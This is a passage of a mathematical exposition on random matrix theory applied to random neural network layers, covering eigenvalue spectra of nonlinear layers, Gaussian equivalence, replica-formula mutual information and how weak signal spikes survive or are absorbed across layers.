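An example compared with itself has $c=1$, and the series adds up to 1. Two independent examples have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.03 for 1,000 inputs. Its square is only 0.001, so the linear term dominates. If the columns of $X$ are the $N$ examples, the matrix of average products is therefore close to

$$\frac{b^2}{d}X^{\mathsf T}X+(1-b^2)I_N .$$

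A linear layer with outputs $b\,Wx+\sqrt{1-b^2}\,z$, where $z$ is independent noise of variance 1, has exactly this matrix. The remainder adds its full variance to the diagonal entries and almost nothing to the others, as noise drawn separately for each example would.

The neglected terms are small, but there are $N^2$ of them. The quadratic ones are all positive and of size about $1/d$. Their average adds at most one isolated eigenvalue, and their variation around this average changes the other eigenvalues by order $\sqrt N/d$. This change goes to zero in the proportional limit. If $N$ grows like $d^2$, however, the change stays the same size, and the quadratic part of the activation function no longer looks like white noise.

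### The spectrum of a nonlinear layer

Pennington and Worah, in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, calculated the spectrum in 2017 for Gaussian weights and Gaussian data, with $d$, $m$ and $N$ in fixed ratios. Let $Y=\varphi(WX)$, and let $M_k$ be the average $k$th power of the eigenvalues of the output covariance matrix $YY^{\mathsf T}/N$. Write $\gamma=d/m$ and $\delta=d/N$, and collect the averages in the series $P(t)=1+\sum_{k\ge1}M_k\gamma^{k-1}t^k$. With output variance 1, their result is

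$$P=1+(1-b^2)\,tQ+\frac{b^2\,tQ}{1-b^2\,tQ},\qquad Q=\bigl(1+\gamma(P-1)\bigr)\bigl(1+\delta(P-1)\bigr).$$

For each $t$ this is a quartic equation in $P$, and its solution determines the eigenvalue density. The equation depends on the activation function only through the mean square of its output and the square of its average slope, and $b^2$ is the ratio of the second to the first. For a linear layer ($b^2=1$) the quartic becomes a cubic that describes the product of two Gaussian matrices. For $b^2=0$ the density is the Marchenko–Pastur law with ratio $m/N$.

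Expanding the equation to second order in $t$ shows what the linear share does. The eigenvalues average 1, and their variance is

$$\frac mN+b^4\,\frac md .$$

The first term comes from the finite number of examples and would be there even if the outputs were pure noise. The second comes from the unequal gains of $W$, which reach the outputs only through the linear part. With $d=m=N$, the variance is 2 for a linear layer, 1.54 for the ReLU, 1.41 for the sign function and 1 for the absolute value.

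Benigni and Péché (2019), in *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*, proved the same formula without assuming Gaussian entries. Weights and data may have any distribution with mean zero and sufficiently light tails, including the uniform distribution often used to initialise weights. Their proof requires the activation function to be smooth, which is true of tanh, the sigmoid and a smoothed ReLU but not of the ReLU itself. They also cite a companion paper by Péché that identifies the limit as the spectrum of an "information plus noise" matrix, the form that Gaussian equivalence predicts. Subtracting the mean of the activation function is a convenience, since without it one very large eigenvalue appears and the rest of the spectrum stays the same.

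Louart and colleagues' theorem treats the data as fixed, so it covers correlated inputs. The limiting spectrum is that of a linear random layer applied to substitute inputs whose Gram matrix equals the matrix of average products above. For such data, though, the limit need not be universal. Louart and colleagues show that the matrix of average products can depend on the whole distribution of the weights, not just its variance, and that a poorly chosen distribution can leave a network unable to separate two Gaussian classes.

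### From layer to layer

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, but they no longer have independent entries, so a theorem about white-noise data cannot simply be applied twice. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, replaced independence with a weaker condition, that different examples be nearly perpendicular to each other, and showed that this condition survives each layer. Let $\mu_\ell$ be the limiting spectrum of the Gram matrix after layer $\ell$, scaled so that its diagonal entries are about 1, and let $m_\ell$ be that layer's width. Their recursion is

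$$\mu_\ell=\mathrm{MP}_{N/m_\ell}\boxtimes\bigl((1-b^2)+b^2\mu_{\ell-1}\bigr).$$

The bracket is the splitting step, which moves every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the previous layer to $1-b^2+b^2\lambda$, closer to 1. The symbol $\boxtimes$ stands for the spreading of the eigenvalues when a Gaussian matrix with $m_\ell$ rows multiplies vectors with this spectrum. Each layer multiplies the variance of the eigenvalues by $b^4$ and then adds $N/m_\ell$. For tanh, $b^4\approx0.87$, so each layer keeps most of the existing variance. For the ReLU, the formula gives only 0.54, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because Fan and Wang require a twice differentiable activation function. They also assume Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers, and widths proportional to $N$.

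To check the recursion on data with structure, they fed 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, through five random layers of width 10,000. Photographs resemble one another too much to be nearly perpendicular, so they first removed the ten directions in which the images varied most. The measured spectrum after the fifth layer agreed closely with the prediction even when they left those ten directions in, so the prediction for the bulk of the spectrum evidently holds under weaker conditions than the theory assumes.

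### An unchanged spectrum can hide a lost signal

When $b^2=0$ and the layer is square, $\varphi(WX)$ has the same limiting spectrum as the white-noise data $X$. Pennington and Worah thought this could be useful because networks train badly when their layers stretch some directions far more than others, and these activation functions seemed to prevent that. They conjectured that the spectrum would stay the same through any number of layers. In simulations with variants of the ReLU, they measured the distance between the spectrum after ten layers and the prediction for one layer. As the width grew, the distance shrank towards zero for the absolute value, but it levelled off for the variants with $b^2$ of about 0.5 or more. Benigni and Péché later proved the conjecture for bounded analytic activation functions and a fixed number of layers. The limit is the Marchenko–Pastur law, with the width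 of the last layer divided by $N$ as its ratio.

Fan and Wang's recursion shows why this is a poor sign that information got through. When $b^2=0$, the bracket equals 1 for any $\mu_{\ell-1}$, so the limiting spectrum of the output does not depend on the input. An input whose variance is concentrated in a few broad patterns comes out with a white-noise spectrum, just as white noise does. The eigenvalue distribution is therefore unchanged only if the input already had a white-noise spectrum.

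A layer that computes absolute values $|w\cdot x|$ gives identical outputs for $x$ and $-x$. If two classes of input are Gaussian with the same covariance, one centred at $\mu$ and the other at $-\mu$, their outputs therefore have exactly the same distribution. No decoder can then use the outputs to tell the classes apart, however large $\mu$ is.

Liao and Couillet (2018), in *On the Spectrum of Random Features Maps of High Dimensional Data*, analysed what different activation functions preserve when the differences between classes are weak compared with the noise. They expanded the matrix of average products one order further than above. Differences between class means enter through a linear coefficient of the activation function, and differences between class covariances through a quadratic one. The identity, the sign function and the error function (a smooth curve much like tanh) have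 only the linear coefficient, the absolute value and the cosine have only the quadratic one, and the ReLU has both. When they ran clustering on simulated Gaussian data, the error function could not separate two classes that differed only in covariance, the absolute value could not separate two classes that differed only in mean, and the ReLU separated both pairs. So a layer with $b^2=0$ can still separate classes that differ in how noisy they are, though whether that helps depends on the task.

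### When the remainder really is noise

Whether the remainder counts as noise depends on how the next stage uses the outputs. A linear readout forms weighted sums of them, as the last layer of most networks does. The error of the best linear estimate of the input depends only on the covariances among the outputs and between outputs and inputs. For a Gaussian input and fixed random weights, the Hermite argument applies again with the roles of weights and inputs exchanged. In the limit these covariances give the same error as a linear layer with layer noise of variance

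$$\tau^2=\frac{1-b^2}{b^2}.$$

The formulas for linear layers therefore give the error directly. For square layers with Gaussian weights and no other noise:

| Activation function | Linear share $b^2$ | Equivalent layer noise $\tau^2$ | Error of the best linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| sign | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
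| absolute value | 0 | infinite | 1 |

Although tanh looks nearly linear, a linear readout of a tanh layer loses a quarter of the input variance, because a square Gaussian matrix has many small singular values.

The activation function adds less error when the input is noisy. If the noise is as strong as the signal ($\sigma^2=1$), the best linear estimate of the clean signal has an error of 0.5 before a square ReLU layer and 0.72 after it, an increase of 0.22. For a clean input, the increase is 0.45. For the ReLU, the equivalent layer noise grows in proportion to the total variance of the input, because the linear share of its output stays the same. For tanh, it grows faster, because the extra variance pushes the weighted sums into the flat parts of the curve.

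The remainder can help even a linear readout memorise. Pennington and Worah trained linear readouts on targets unrelated to the inputs. Suppose there are twice as many examples as input dimensions and as many layer outputs as examples ($N=m=2d$). According to their formula, a readout from a linear layer then leaves half of the target variance unexplained, because the layer's outputs span only $d$ dimensions. With any nonlinear activation function, an unregularised readout fits all the targets. When they penalised large readout weights, activation functions with a small linear share fitted the targets better. Their simulations, each using a new random polynomial as the activation function, matched the theoretical curves, which depend on the activation function only through $b^2$.

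A nonlinear decoder can extract much more information from the remainder. Without noise, it can undo tanh, which is strictly increasing, and then invert $W$, so the error drops from 0.24 to zero. For a ReLU layer with four outputs per input, the best linear estimate has an error of 0.10. But about half of the outputs are positive, and each positive output equals its weighted sum, so a decoder can recover the input exactly by solving roughly two linear equations per unknown. With the absolute value, $2d-1$ outputs determine the input up to its overall sign for almost every choice of weights. In all three cases, Gaussian equivalence treats information as lost even though a nonlinear decoder could recover it.

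The number of examples also matters. When $N$, $m$ and $d$ grow in proportion, several theorems guarantee that a linear readout trained on the outputs performs as it would on the Gaussian substitute. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied the case where $N$ and $m$ grow like $d^2$. The linear-plus-white-noise form no longer holds there, so they tested a less restrictive substitute, Gaussian vectors with the same means and covariances as the true outputs. For simulations with 50 inputs and ReLU outputs, they chose two targets for which this substitute predicts identical errors: a random polynomial in all the inputs and a function of a single direction of the input.

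The prediction was right in every case for the random polynomial, but for the single direction it was right only if both training and testing used the squared error. Training with the hinge loss, a common choice for classifiers, or counting misclassified examples at the test made it wrong. A readout that has learned a single-direction target produces predictions with a component proportional to the square of one Gaussian variable. The Gaussian substitute gives this component the right variance but the wrong shape, and the squared error depends only on the variance. Wen and colleagues correct the substitute by keeping a few non-Gaussian features along the directions that the target depends on, and they prove that this version gives the right errors for a large class of losses and targets.

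### Shannon information and the replica formula

Mutual information depends on what any possible decoder could recover, so Gaussian equivalence cannot give its value. For a Gaussian input, however, it gives a lower bound, by the argument of Tanner and Ughi. Each output of a square, noiseless sign layer takes only two values, so the layer passes on at most $\ln2=0.69$ nats per input dimension. The equivalent linear layer has $\tau^2=0.57$, for which the log-determinant formula gives 0.41 nats, so the true figure lies between 0.41 and 0.69.

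Statistical physics has a formula for the true figure, and *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, by Marylou Gabrié and colleagues, extends it to networks of several layers. For one layer with independent Gaussian weights of variance $1/d$, the formula gives the entropy of the output as

$$\frac{h(y)}{d}\;\to\;\min\left[\,i(q)+\frac1\gamma\,h_{\text{out}}(e)-\frac{qe}{2}\right],$$

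where the minimum runs over all pairs $(q,e)$ at which the bracket is stationary. As in the derivation for linear layers, $e$ is the reconstruction error and $q$ the signal-to-noise ratio of a single input coordinate. The term $i(q)$ is the mutual information between one coordinate and a copy of it with Gaussian noise of variance $1/q$. The term $h_{\text{out}}(e)$ is the entropy of one output for someone who already knows its weighted sum up to an error of variance $e$. A calculation over thousands of dimensions shrinks to two numbers and a few one-dimensional integrals.

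For a Gaussian input and a linear layer with noise, the two conditions for a stationary point become $e=1/(1+q)$ and $q=1/(\gamma(e+\tau^2))$. For a square layer, they combine into the same quadratic equation for the reconstruction error that the Marchenko–Pastur law gave. For the noiseless sign layer, solving the conditions numerically gives $q\approx0.95$, $e\approx0.51$ and an information of 0.60 nats per input dimension. This is 86% of the most that the layer's two-valued outputs could carry, and the Gaussian bound of 0.41 is about a third lower. The remainder of the sign function barely helps with reconstruction, however, since the best possible decoder has an error of 0.51 and a linear one 0.52.

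Gabrié and colleagues extend the single-layer formula to several layers by chaining it. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, so the term $i(q)$ for the second layer requires the entropy of noisy first-layer outputs, which the first-layer formula provides. Each layer adds four unknowns. The weights no longer have to be Gaussian, but the matrices of different layers must be independent of one another, and each must be orthogonally invariant, meaning that its singular vectors point in uniformly random directions. The singular values can be anything, and they enter the formula through their distribution.

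The derivation is heuristic. To average the logarithm of a probability over random weights, physicists calculate the average of its $a$th power for whole numbers $a$, as if there were $a$ copies or "replicas" of the system, and then let $a$ go to zero. Neither that last step nor the usual assumption that all the replicas are alike has a general justification. By 2018 mathematicians had proved the formula by other means for a single layer with Gaussian weights and almost any activation function, and for linear layers with many other kinds of weights. Gabrié and colleagues added a proof for two nonlinear layers with Gaussian weights. They assume smooth, bounded activation functions and inputs with independent, bounded coordinates, but note that known approximation arguments relax these conditions to cover functions such as the ReLU. For deeper nonlinear networks, or for weights that are orthogonally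 invariant but not Gaussian, the formula was still a conjecture.

### Measuring entropy at width 1,000

The two-layer theorem gave Gabrié and colleagues a rare high-dimensional case in which they could test other methods against the right answer. They took networks with 1,000 inputs and two layers of width 1,000, drew Gaussian inputs and weights, and varied the standard deviation of the weights from a tenth of the usual value to ten times it. To keep the entropies finite, they added Gaussian noise of variance $10^{-5}$ just before the activation function. They compared the replica formula with two general-purpose estimators, each given 1,000 samples of the outputs. One estimator fits a mixture of Gaussians to the samples, and the other uses the distances between nearest neighbours.

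The entropy of the linear network grows steadily with the logarithm of the weight scale. With hardtanh, a piecewise linear version of tanh that clips values at −1 and 1, the entropy follows that of the linear network while the weights are small, then peaks and falls because more outputs are clipped. With ReLU, the entropy keeps growing, but at half the slope of the linear network, because half of the outputs are zero whatever the weight scale and only the other half contribute.

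For the linear and hardtanh networks, the sample-based estimators followed the right trend but were systematically too high. Their error was more misleading for the ReLU network, where the estimated entropy grew as fast as the linear network's. A thousand points in a thousand dimensions are too sparse to show that half of the coordinates are exactly zero at any given point. The replica formula gets this right because it includes the activation function. However, it works only for networks that satisfy its assumptions, while the estimators can be applied to samples from any network.

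Even without training, larger weights increase entropy with ReLU and, beyond a certain point, decrease it with hardtanh. Gabrié and colleagues found the same pattern in the mutual information between input and layer. If weights grow during training, a change in mutual information may therefore reflect the shape of the activation function as much as anything the network has learned.

### Training with frozen singular vectors

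Training destroys the independence that the formula requires. To get around this, Gabrié and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as $W=USV$, where $U$ and $V$ hold the singular vectors and $S$ the singular values, froze $U$ and $V$ at their random starting values, and trained only $S$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then has 1,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The singular values must also stay uncorrelated across layers, which the construction does not guarantee.

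The replica formula could be tested on linear networks, where the exact information is available in closed form. The networks had three of these restricted layers followed by an unrestricted one, and learned to imitate a random linear map with four outputs. Over five runs at each width from 100 to 1,500, the formula stayed close to the exact value throughout training. Its errors grew somewhat with depth and fell sharply with width. The information that the hidden layers carried about the input rose throughout training, and the networks generalised well.

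For nonlinear networks there is no exact value to check the formula against, and Gabrié and colleagues assumed that it remains correct. They generated inputs of dimension 500 from 100 hidden Gaussian numbers through a random linear map with a little noise. The network had to find the sign of the first hidden number, so the other 99 were irrelevant. Two five-layer networks, one with ReLU and one with hardtanh layers interleaved with linear ones, reached 99.1% and 99.6% accuracy on held-out data. In both, the information between the input and every hidden layer fell during learning after a brief initial rise, which was longer and more noticeable with hardtanh. The fall was no stronger in deeper layers. The hardtanh network's accuracy on held-out data kept up with its training accuracy even while two of its layers were not yet compressing. The published curves come from single runs, though repeat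 runs looked qualitatively the same.

These runs bear on a dispute about why neural networks generalise. According to the information bottleneck theory, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, a good representation keeps the information relevant to the label and discards the rest of the input. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that very small networks do this by themselves during ordinary training, first fitting the labels and then compressing the input. Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the measurements in 2018 and saw compression with activation functions that level off on both sides, but not with the ReLU. Goldfeld and colleagues attributed the compression seen in binned estimates to clustering. The runs with frozen singular vectors support each side in part. Information about the input did fall in a ReLU network, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby would have predicted,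 and the calculation needed no bins. But it rose in the linear networks, which also generalised, and Gabrié and colleagues found no clear link between compression and performance on new data. Their networks ran without noise, and they used the noise variance of $10^{-5}$ only in the calculation, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary".

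## When a weak signal survives a noisy input

The average cat photograph may differ from the average dog photograph along a single direction of the input, and the difference can be tiny compared with the total noise in the input. Random matrix theory predicts whether, and how clearly, such a direction still stands out after a random layer.

### A few directions in noise

Put the $N$ input examples in the columns of a $d\times N$ matrix and write it as

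$$X=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\theta_i\,u_iv_i^{\mathsf T}+Z.$$

In this spiked data model, the number of signals $r$ stays fixed while $d$ and $N$ grow. Each $u_i$ is a signal direction, a unit vector with $d$ entries. Each $v_i$ is a label vector, a unit vector with one entry per example that measures how much of the signal the example contains. The strength of signal $i$ is $\theta_i$. The entries of $Z$ are independent Gaussian noise with variance $1/d$, so every column has length close to 1.

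With two classes of equal size and a single signal, the entries of $v$ are $+1/\sqrt N$ for one class and $-1/\sqrt N$ for the other, and the class centres lie $\theta/\sqrt N$ from the origin on opposite sides. The noise along $u$ has standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, so each centre is $\theta\sqrt{d/N}$ standard deviations from the midpoint, which equals $\theta$ when $N=d$. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 examples and $\theta=2$, the centres are 0.063 from the origin, compared with a noise vector of length 1. Someone who knew $u$ could still classify 97.7% of the examples correctly by the sign of their projection onto it.

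The network is not given $u$. The natural way to look for the signal is to compute the leading eigenvector of the Gram matrix $X^{\mathsf T}X$, which has one entry per example, and compare it with the labels. Signal alignment here is the squared overlap between this eigenvector and $v$. The examples are the same in every layer, so $v$ can serve as the true signal throughout the network. The vector $u$ would be a poor reference because it has $d$ entries, while a layer has $m$ outputs.

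### The threshold

Without a signal, the eigenvalues of $X^{\mathsf T}X$ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with ratio $c_0=N/d$, and the largest one sits at the upper edge, $(1+\sqrt{c_0})^2$. One might expect a weak signal to push it up a little. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that in the proportional limit it does nothing of the kind until $\theta$ reaches

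$$\theta=c_0^{1/4}=(N/d)^{1/4}.$$

At or below this value the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge, and the alignment tends to zero. Above it one eigenvalue, the spike, leaves the bulk and settles at

$$\lambda=\frac{(1+\theta^2)(c_0+\theta^2)}{\theta^2},$$

and the alignment tends to

$$1-\frac{c_0(1+\theta^2)}{\theta^2(\theta^2+c_0)}.$$

For $N=d$ the threshold is 1 and the alignment is $1-1/\theta^2$, which gives 0.31 at $\theta=1.2$ and 0.75 at $\theta=2$. At $\theta=1$ the alignment is zero, although someone who knew $u$ could still sort 84% of the examples correctly. So below the threshold the leading eigenvector is no longer useful, but the data still contain plenty of signal.

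More examples make a signal easier to find, because although the threshold rises with $N$, $\theta$ rises faster. For two classes with fixed centres, $\theta$ grows like $\sqrt N$, while the threshold grows like $N^{1/4}$. The distance of each centre from the midpoint, measured in standard deviations of the noise, has to exceed $(d/N)^{1/4}$, which is 1 for $N=d$ and 0.5 for $N=16d$.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi explain the threshold by showing that a separate singular value $z$ of $X$ must solve $D(z)=1/\theta^2$. The function $D$ depends only on the singular values $s$ of the noise. It is the average of $z/(z^2-s^2)$ over the rows of the noise matrix multiplied by the same average over its columns, and it decreases as $z$ moves away from the bulk. At the edge it equals $1/\sqrt{c_0}$, so a signal with $1/\theta^2$ larger than that has no solution outside the bulk and produces no spike.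 $D$ is finite at the edge because few noise singular values lie close to it: their density falls to zero there like a square root. If the noise were a square orthogonal matrix, all its singular values would be exactly 1, $D$ would be infinite at the edge, and every signal, however weak, would produce a separate singular value.

This is one case of the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) studied complex Gaussian samples whose covariance matrix has all but a few eigenvalues equal to 1. They found that the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if some true eigenvalue exceeds $1+\sqrt{d/N}$, the same condition as above. They conjectured the same critical value for real data, but said that the critical value came from the details of the computation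 and that they had no intuitive explanation for it. Above the threshold, the sample eigenvalue is larger than the true one because noise adds to the variance along the leading eigenvector. In a simulated example in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the largest true eigenvalue is 2.5 and the largest sample eigenvalue is considerably larger.

The threshold is sharp only in the limit of large $d$ and $N$. According to *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009), at fixed $d$ and $N$ the probability of losing the signal direction rises as the noise grows, and the loss sets in roughly when the signal's eigenvalue is of the same order as the largest noise eigenvalue.

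### What a random layer does to a spike

Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, track such spikes through a network with random Gaussian weights of variance 1. They divide each layer's outputs by the square root of its width, which keeps the length of every example close to 1. The activation function's output has mean 0 and variance 1, and its linear share is $b^2$. Their Theorem 3 gives the position and alignment of each spike after every layer. The calculation for one layer has two steps.

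In the first step, average over the weights. The matrix of average products between the outputs for different examples is close to $b^2X^{\mathsf T}X+(1-b^2)I_N$, as in the previous section. A spike at $\lambda$ moves to

$$p=b^2\lambda+1-b^2,$$

and the bulk eigenvalues move by the same rule, which brings the spike closer to them. The eigenvectors don't change, so this step costs no alignment. For the spectrum of the bulk it was enough that the approximation holds for most eigenvalues. For a spike it has to hold in every direction at once, and Wang and colleagues use the stronger version.

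The second step accounts for the finite width. Each of the $m$ outputs has its own random weights, so the layer's Gram matrix is an estimate of the matrix of average products from $m$ independent samples. This is the BBP situation again, with outputs in the role of samples. Let $t$ run over the bulk eigenvalues after the first step, write $c_1=N/m$, and define

$$A=\text{average of }\frac{t}{p-t},\qquad B=\text{average of }\left(\frac{t}{p-t}\right)^2 .$$

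Written this way, the theorem has a simple form. If $c_1B$ is 1 or more, the bulk absorbs the spike. Otherwise the spike settles at $p(1+c_1A)$, and the layer multiplies the alignment by

$$R=\frac{1-c_1B}{1+c_1A}.$$

Both averages are positive for a spike above the bulk, so $R$ is below 1. They are large when $p$ is close to the bulk. As the layer gets wider, $c_1$ goes to zero and $R$ goes to 1 for any nonzero linear share. The activation function therefore reduces $R$ indirectly, by bringing the spike closer to the bulk, where the finite width mixes the two more.

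### One case worked through

Let $N=d$ and $\theta=2$. The input bulk runs from 0 to 4, the spike lies at $5^2/4=6.25$, and the alignment is $1-1/4=0.75$.

Start with a linear layer of width $N$, for which $b^2=1$, $p=6.25$ and $c_1=1$. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law with ratio 1, the average of $1/(\lambda-t)$ is

$$\tfrac12\left(1-\sqrt{1-4/\lambda}\right)=\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.2,$$

and the average of $1/(\lambda-t)^2$ is $1/(\lambda^2\sqrt{1-4/\lambda})=0.0427$. Since $t/(p-t)=p/(p-t)-1$,

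$$A=6.25\times0.2-1=0.25,\qquad B=6.25^2\times0.0427-2\times1.25+1=0.167.$$

The factor is $R=0.833/1.25=0.667$, and the alignment falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

If the layer is four times as wide, $A$ and $B$ stay the same but $c_1$ becomes ¼, so $R=0.958/1.0625=0.902$ and the alignment is 0.68.

With width $N$ again and an activation function with $b^2=0.5$, the spike first moves to $p=3.625$ and the bulk shrinks to the range from 0.5 to 2.5. The ratio $t/(p-t)$ becomes $7.25/(6.25-t)-1$, where $t$ now stands for an old eigenvalue. The same two averages then give $A=7.25\times0.2-1=0.45$ and $B=7.25^2\times0.0427-2\times1.45+1=0.343$. The factor is $0.657/1.45=0.453$, and the alignment is 0.34.

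| | Edge of the bulk | Spike | Factor $R$ | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4.00 | 6.25 | | 0.75 |
| Linear layer, width $N$ | 6.75 | 7.81 | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| Linear layer, width $4N$ | 4.85 | 6.64 | 0.902 | 0.68 |
| $b^2=0.5$, width $N$ | 4.97 | 5.26 | 0.453 | 0.34 |

The linear layer of width $N$ has a larger spike than the input, but the spike's alignment is lower. The edge of the bulk has moved up even more, so an eigenvalue's size means little unless it is compared with the edge.

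A layer also raises the threshold. A signal in the input needs only $\theta>1$, but after a linear layer of width $N$ the condition $c_1B<1$ becomes $\theta>\sqrt2$. With $b^2=0.5$, the threshold is about 1.58. At $\theta=1.3$, someone who knew $u$ could sort 90% of the examples correctly, but the signal's alignment falls from 0.41 in the input to zero after one linear layer of this width.

### Why alignment can only fall with depth

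Wang and colleagues extend the calculation to several layers by using each layer's output spectrum as the next layer's input. The final alignment is the input alignment multiplied by one factor $R$ per layer. Every factor is below 1, so the alignment can only fall, and a spike that the bulk has absorbed doesn't come back in a later random layer. Different signals don't mix, because one signal's eigenvector has zero overlap with the label vectors of the others. Their Corollary 4 applies the theorem to the spiked data model and shows that a signal is still visible after layer $\ell$ only if it was above $(N/d)^{1/4}$ in the input and met the condition $c_kB<1$ at every layer $k$ up to $\ell$.

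For linear layers of equal width and $N=d$ the product simplifies. Every layer subtracts the same amount from the alignment, namely

$$\frac{c_1(\theta^2+1)}{\theta^2(\theta^2+c_1)},\qquad c_1=\frac Nm .$$

With $\theta=2$ and width $N$, the alignment falls by 0.25 per layer, from 0.75 to 0.50 to 0.25, and reaches zero at the third layer. With width $4N$, the loss is 0.074 per layer and the signal lasts for ten layers. For wide layers, the loss per layer is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so the number of layers that a signal survives grows roughly in proportion to the width. Nonlinearity greatly reduces this number. With $b^2=0.5$ and width $N$, $B$ is 2.1 at the second layer, and the bulk absorbs the spike there.

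A square Gaussian layer without an activation function or layer noise loses no information, and a readout trained on labels could undo the weights. The signal only becomes less prominent to anyone who looks at the outputs without knowing the weights or the labels. A square orthogonal linear layer preserves the signal's prominence too, because it leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so the alignment stays at 0.75.

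Benigni and Péché (2022), in *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks*, note that training is fastest along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A readout should therefore learn a signal with its own spike early. A signal inside the bulk is spread over many eigenvectors, and the readout has to combine all of them to recover it.

### Simulations, before and after training

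Wang and colleagues illustrate how spikes are absorbed with a mixture of three Gaussian components, with strengths 2.0, 1.18 and 1.0. They used 5,000 examples, 15,000 inputs, two layers of width 15,000 and a rescaled arctangent activation, and plotted the eigenvalues against the predicted bulk and spikes. The input threshold is $(1/3)^{1/4}=0.76$, so all three signals produce a spike in the input. For linear layers the threshold would rise to 1.00 after the first layer and 1.18 after the second, and the arctangent, which is nearly linear, raises both a little further. By the theorem, two spikes remain after the first layer and one after the second. The two weaker signals lie almost exactly at the points where they disappear, so they test the formula closely, but they are also the cases where a finite network is least likely to show a clean break.

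A second experiment used one signal with $\theta=2.5$ and tanh networks of width 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 10,240, and measured how well the leading eigenvector aligned with the labels at each layer over ten runs. The alignment lasted through more layers in the wider networks, which is the effect of $c_1$ in the formula for $R$.

The third experiment used a weaker signal, $\theta=1.8$, and trained the networks by gradient descent for 0, 10, 20 or 50 steps. The weights and learning rates were scaled so that the hidden layers of a wide network could change appreciably. At random initialisation the alignment fell with depth, as before, but after 50 steps it could increase from layer to layer. The theorem doesn't apply after training because it requires weights that are independent of the data. Gradient descent uses the labels, so it can turn the weights towards the signal, and a layer with such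 weights amplifies the signal relative to the noise.

The result for trained networks with many layers comes only from simulation, and the theoretical curves in that experiment describe random initialisation. Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about training, but only for a two-layer network after a few gradient steps, when the weight matrix has gained a spike of its own. They compute the alignment on fresh test data, so memorised labels can't contribute to it. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the term "BBP time" for the moment when such a spike first leaves the bulk of the weight spectrum.

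### What the theorem requires

The result requires Gaussian weights and a fixed number of layers whose widths grow in proportion to $N$. Three other conditions also restrict where it applies.

The spikes have to stay bounded as $N$ grows. With two classes, this means the distance between the centres must shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, because $\theta$ grows without limit if the distance stays fixed. With centres at 0.3 from the origin and $N=d=1{,}000$, $\theta$ is 9.5. If the formulas still held at that value, the input alignment would be 0.99 and a linear layer of width $N$ would lower it by only 0.01. The theory is about signals that are barely visible, and it adds little when the classes are far apart.

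The inputs also have to be nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length, with deviations that shrink faster than $N^{-1/3}$. Independent Gaussian inputs satisfy this easily, since their deviations are of order $N^{-1/2}$. The signal has to be spread over many examples, so that no small group accounts for most of $v$. Classes that each contain a fixed share of the examples meet this condition. Photographs don't meet the condition on angles and lengths, and Fan and Wang's successful test on them was about the bulk, so it provides little evidence about the positions and alignments of spikes.

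Finally, the activation function must be twice differentiable with bounded first and second derivatives, its linear share must be nonzero, and its second derivative must average zero over a standard Gaussian input. Odd functions such as tanh and the arctangent meet these conditions. If the linear share is zero, spikes of bounded size don't pass through a layer. The condition on the second derivative's average means that the quadratic Hermite coefficient $a_2$ is zero. The ReLU fails this condition, and its kink means it isn't twice differentiable either.

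### Spikes without a signal

When $a_2$ isn't zero, a layer can produce a spike from data that contain no signal. Benigni and Péché proved this for weight and input matrices that both have independent entries.

This happens because weight vectors differ slightly in length. Suppose the weights have variance $1/d$, so the squared length of a weight vector $w$ averages 1. An output with a longer $w$ receives weighted sums with a larger variance. If the function has a quadratic part, this shifts the average output by about $a_2(|w|^2-1)/\sqrt2$. With Gaussian weights the typical shift is $a_2/\sqrt d$, which is at most about 0.03 for $d = 1{,}000$. But each output's shift is the same for all $N$ examples, so together the shifts form a rank-one matrix that can produce a spike outside the bulk. Differences in length between input vectors have a similar effect, except that each example's shift is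 shared across outputs. When both kinds of difference are present, two spikes can appear.

Benigni and Péché give the exact position for activation functions with a linear share of zero. Let $\kappa$ be the kurtosis of the weights or of the inputs, whichever is larger, minus 1. The kurtosis is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian and 1 for a coin flip between +1 and −1. The strength of the spike is

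$$\alpha=\frac{a_2^2\,\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac md .$$

The spike separates from the bulk if $\alpha>\sqrt{m/N}$, and the largest eigenvalue of the output covariance matrix is then $(1+\alpha)(m/N+\alpha)/\alpha$. In an example with inputs of ±1, the activation function $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$, $m=d$ and $N=10d$, the bulk ends at 1.73. If all the weights are ±1, the weight vectors have the same length and there is no spike. The formula gives a spike at 1.98 when three quarters of the weights are Gaussian and the rest are ±1, and at 2.20 when all of them are Gaussian.

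The spike is an exception to the universality of the bulk, which depends on the weight distribution only through its variance. When $b^2=0$, the bulk depends on the layer's shape only through $m/N$, but the spike also grows with $m/d$, so wide layers are more likely to have one. If $a_2$ is zero, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk.

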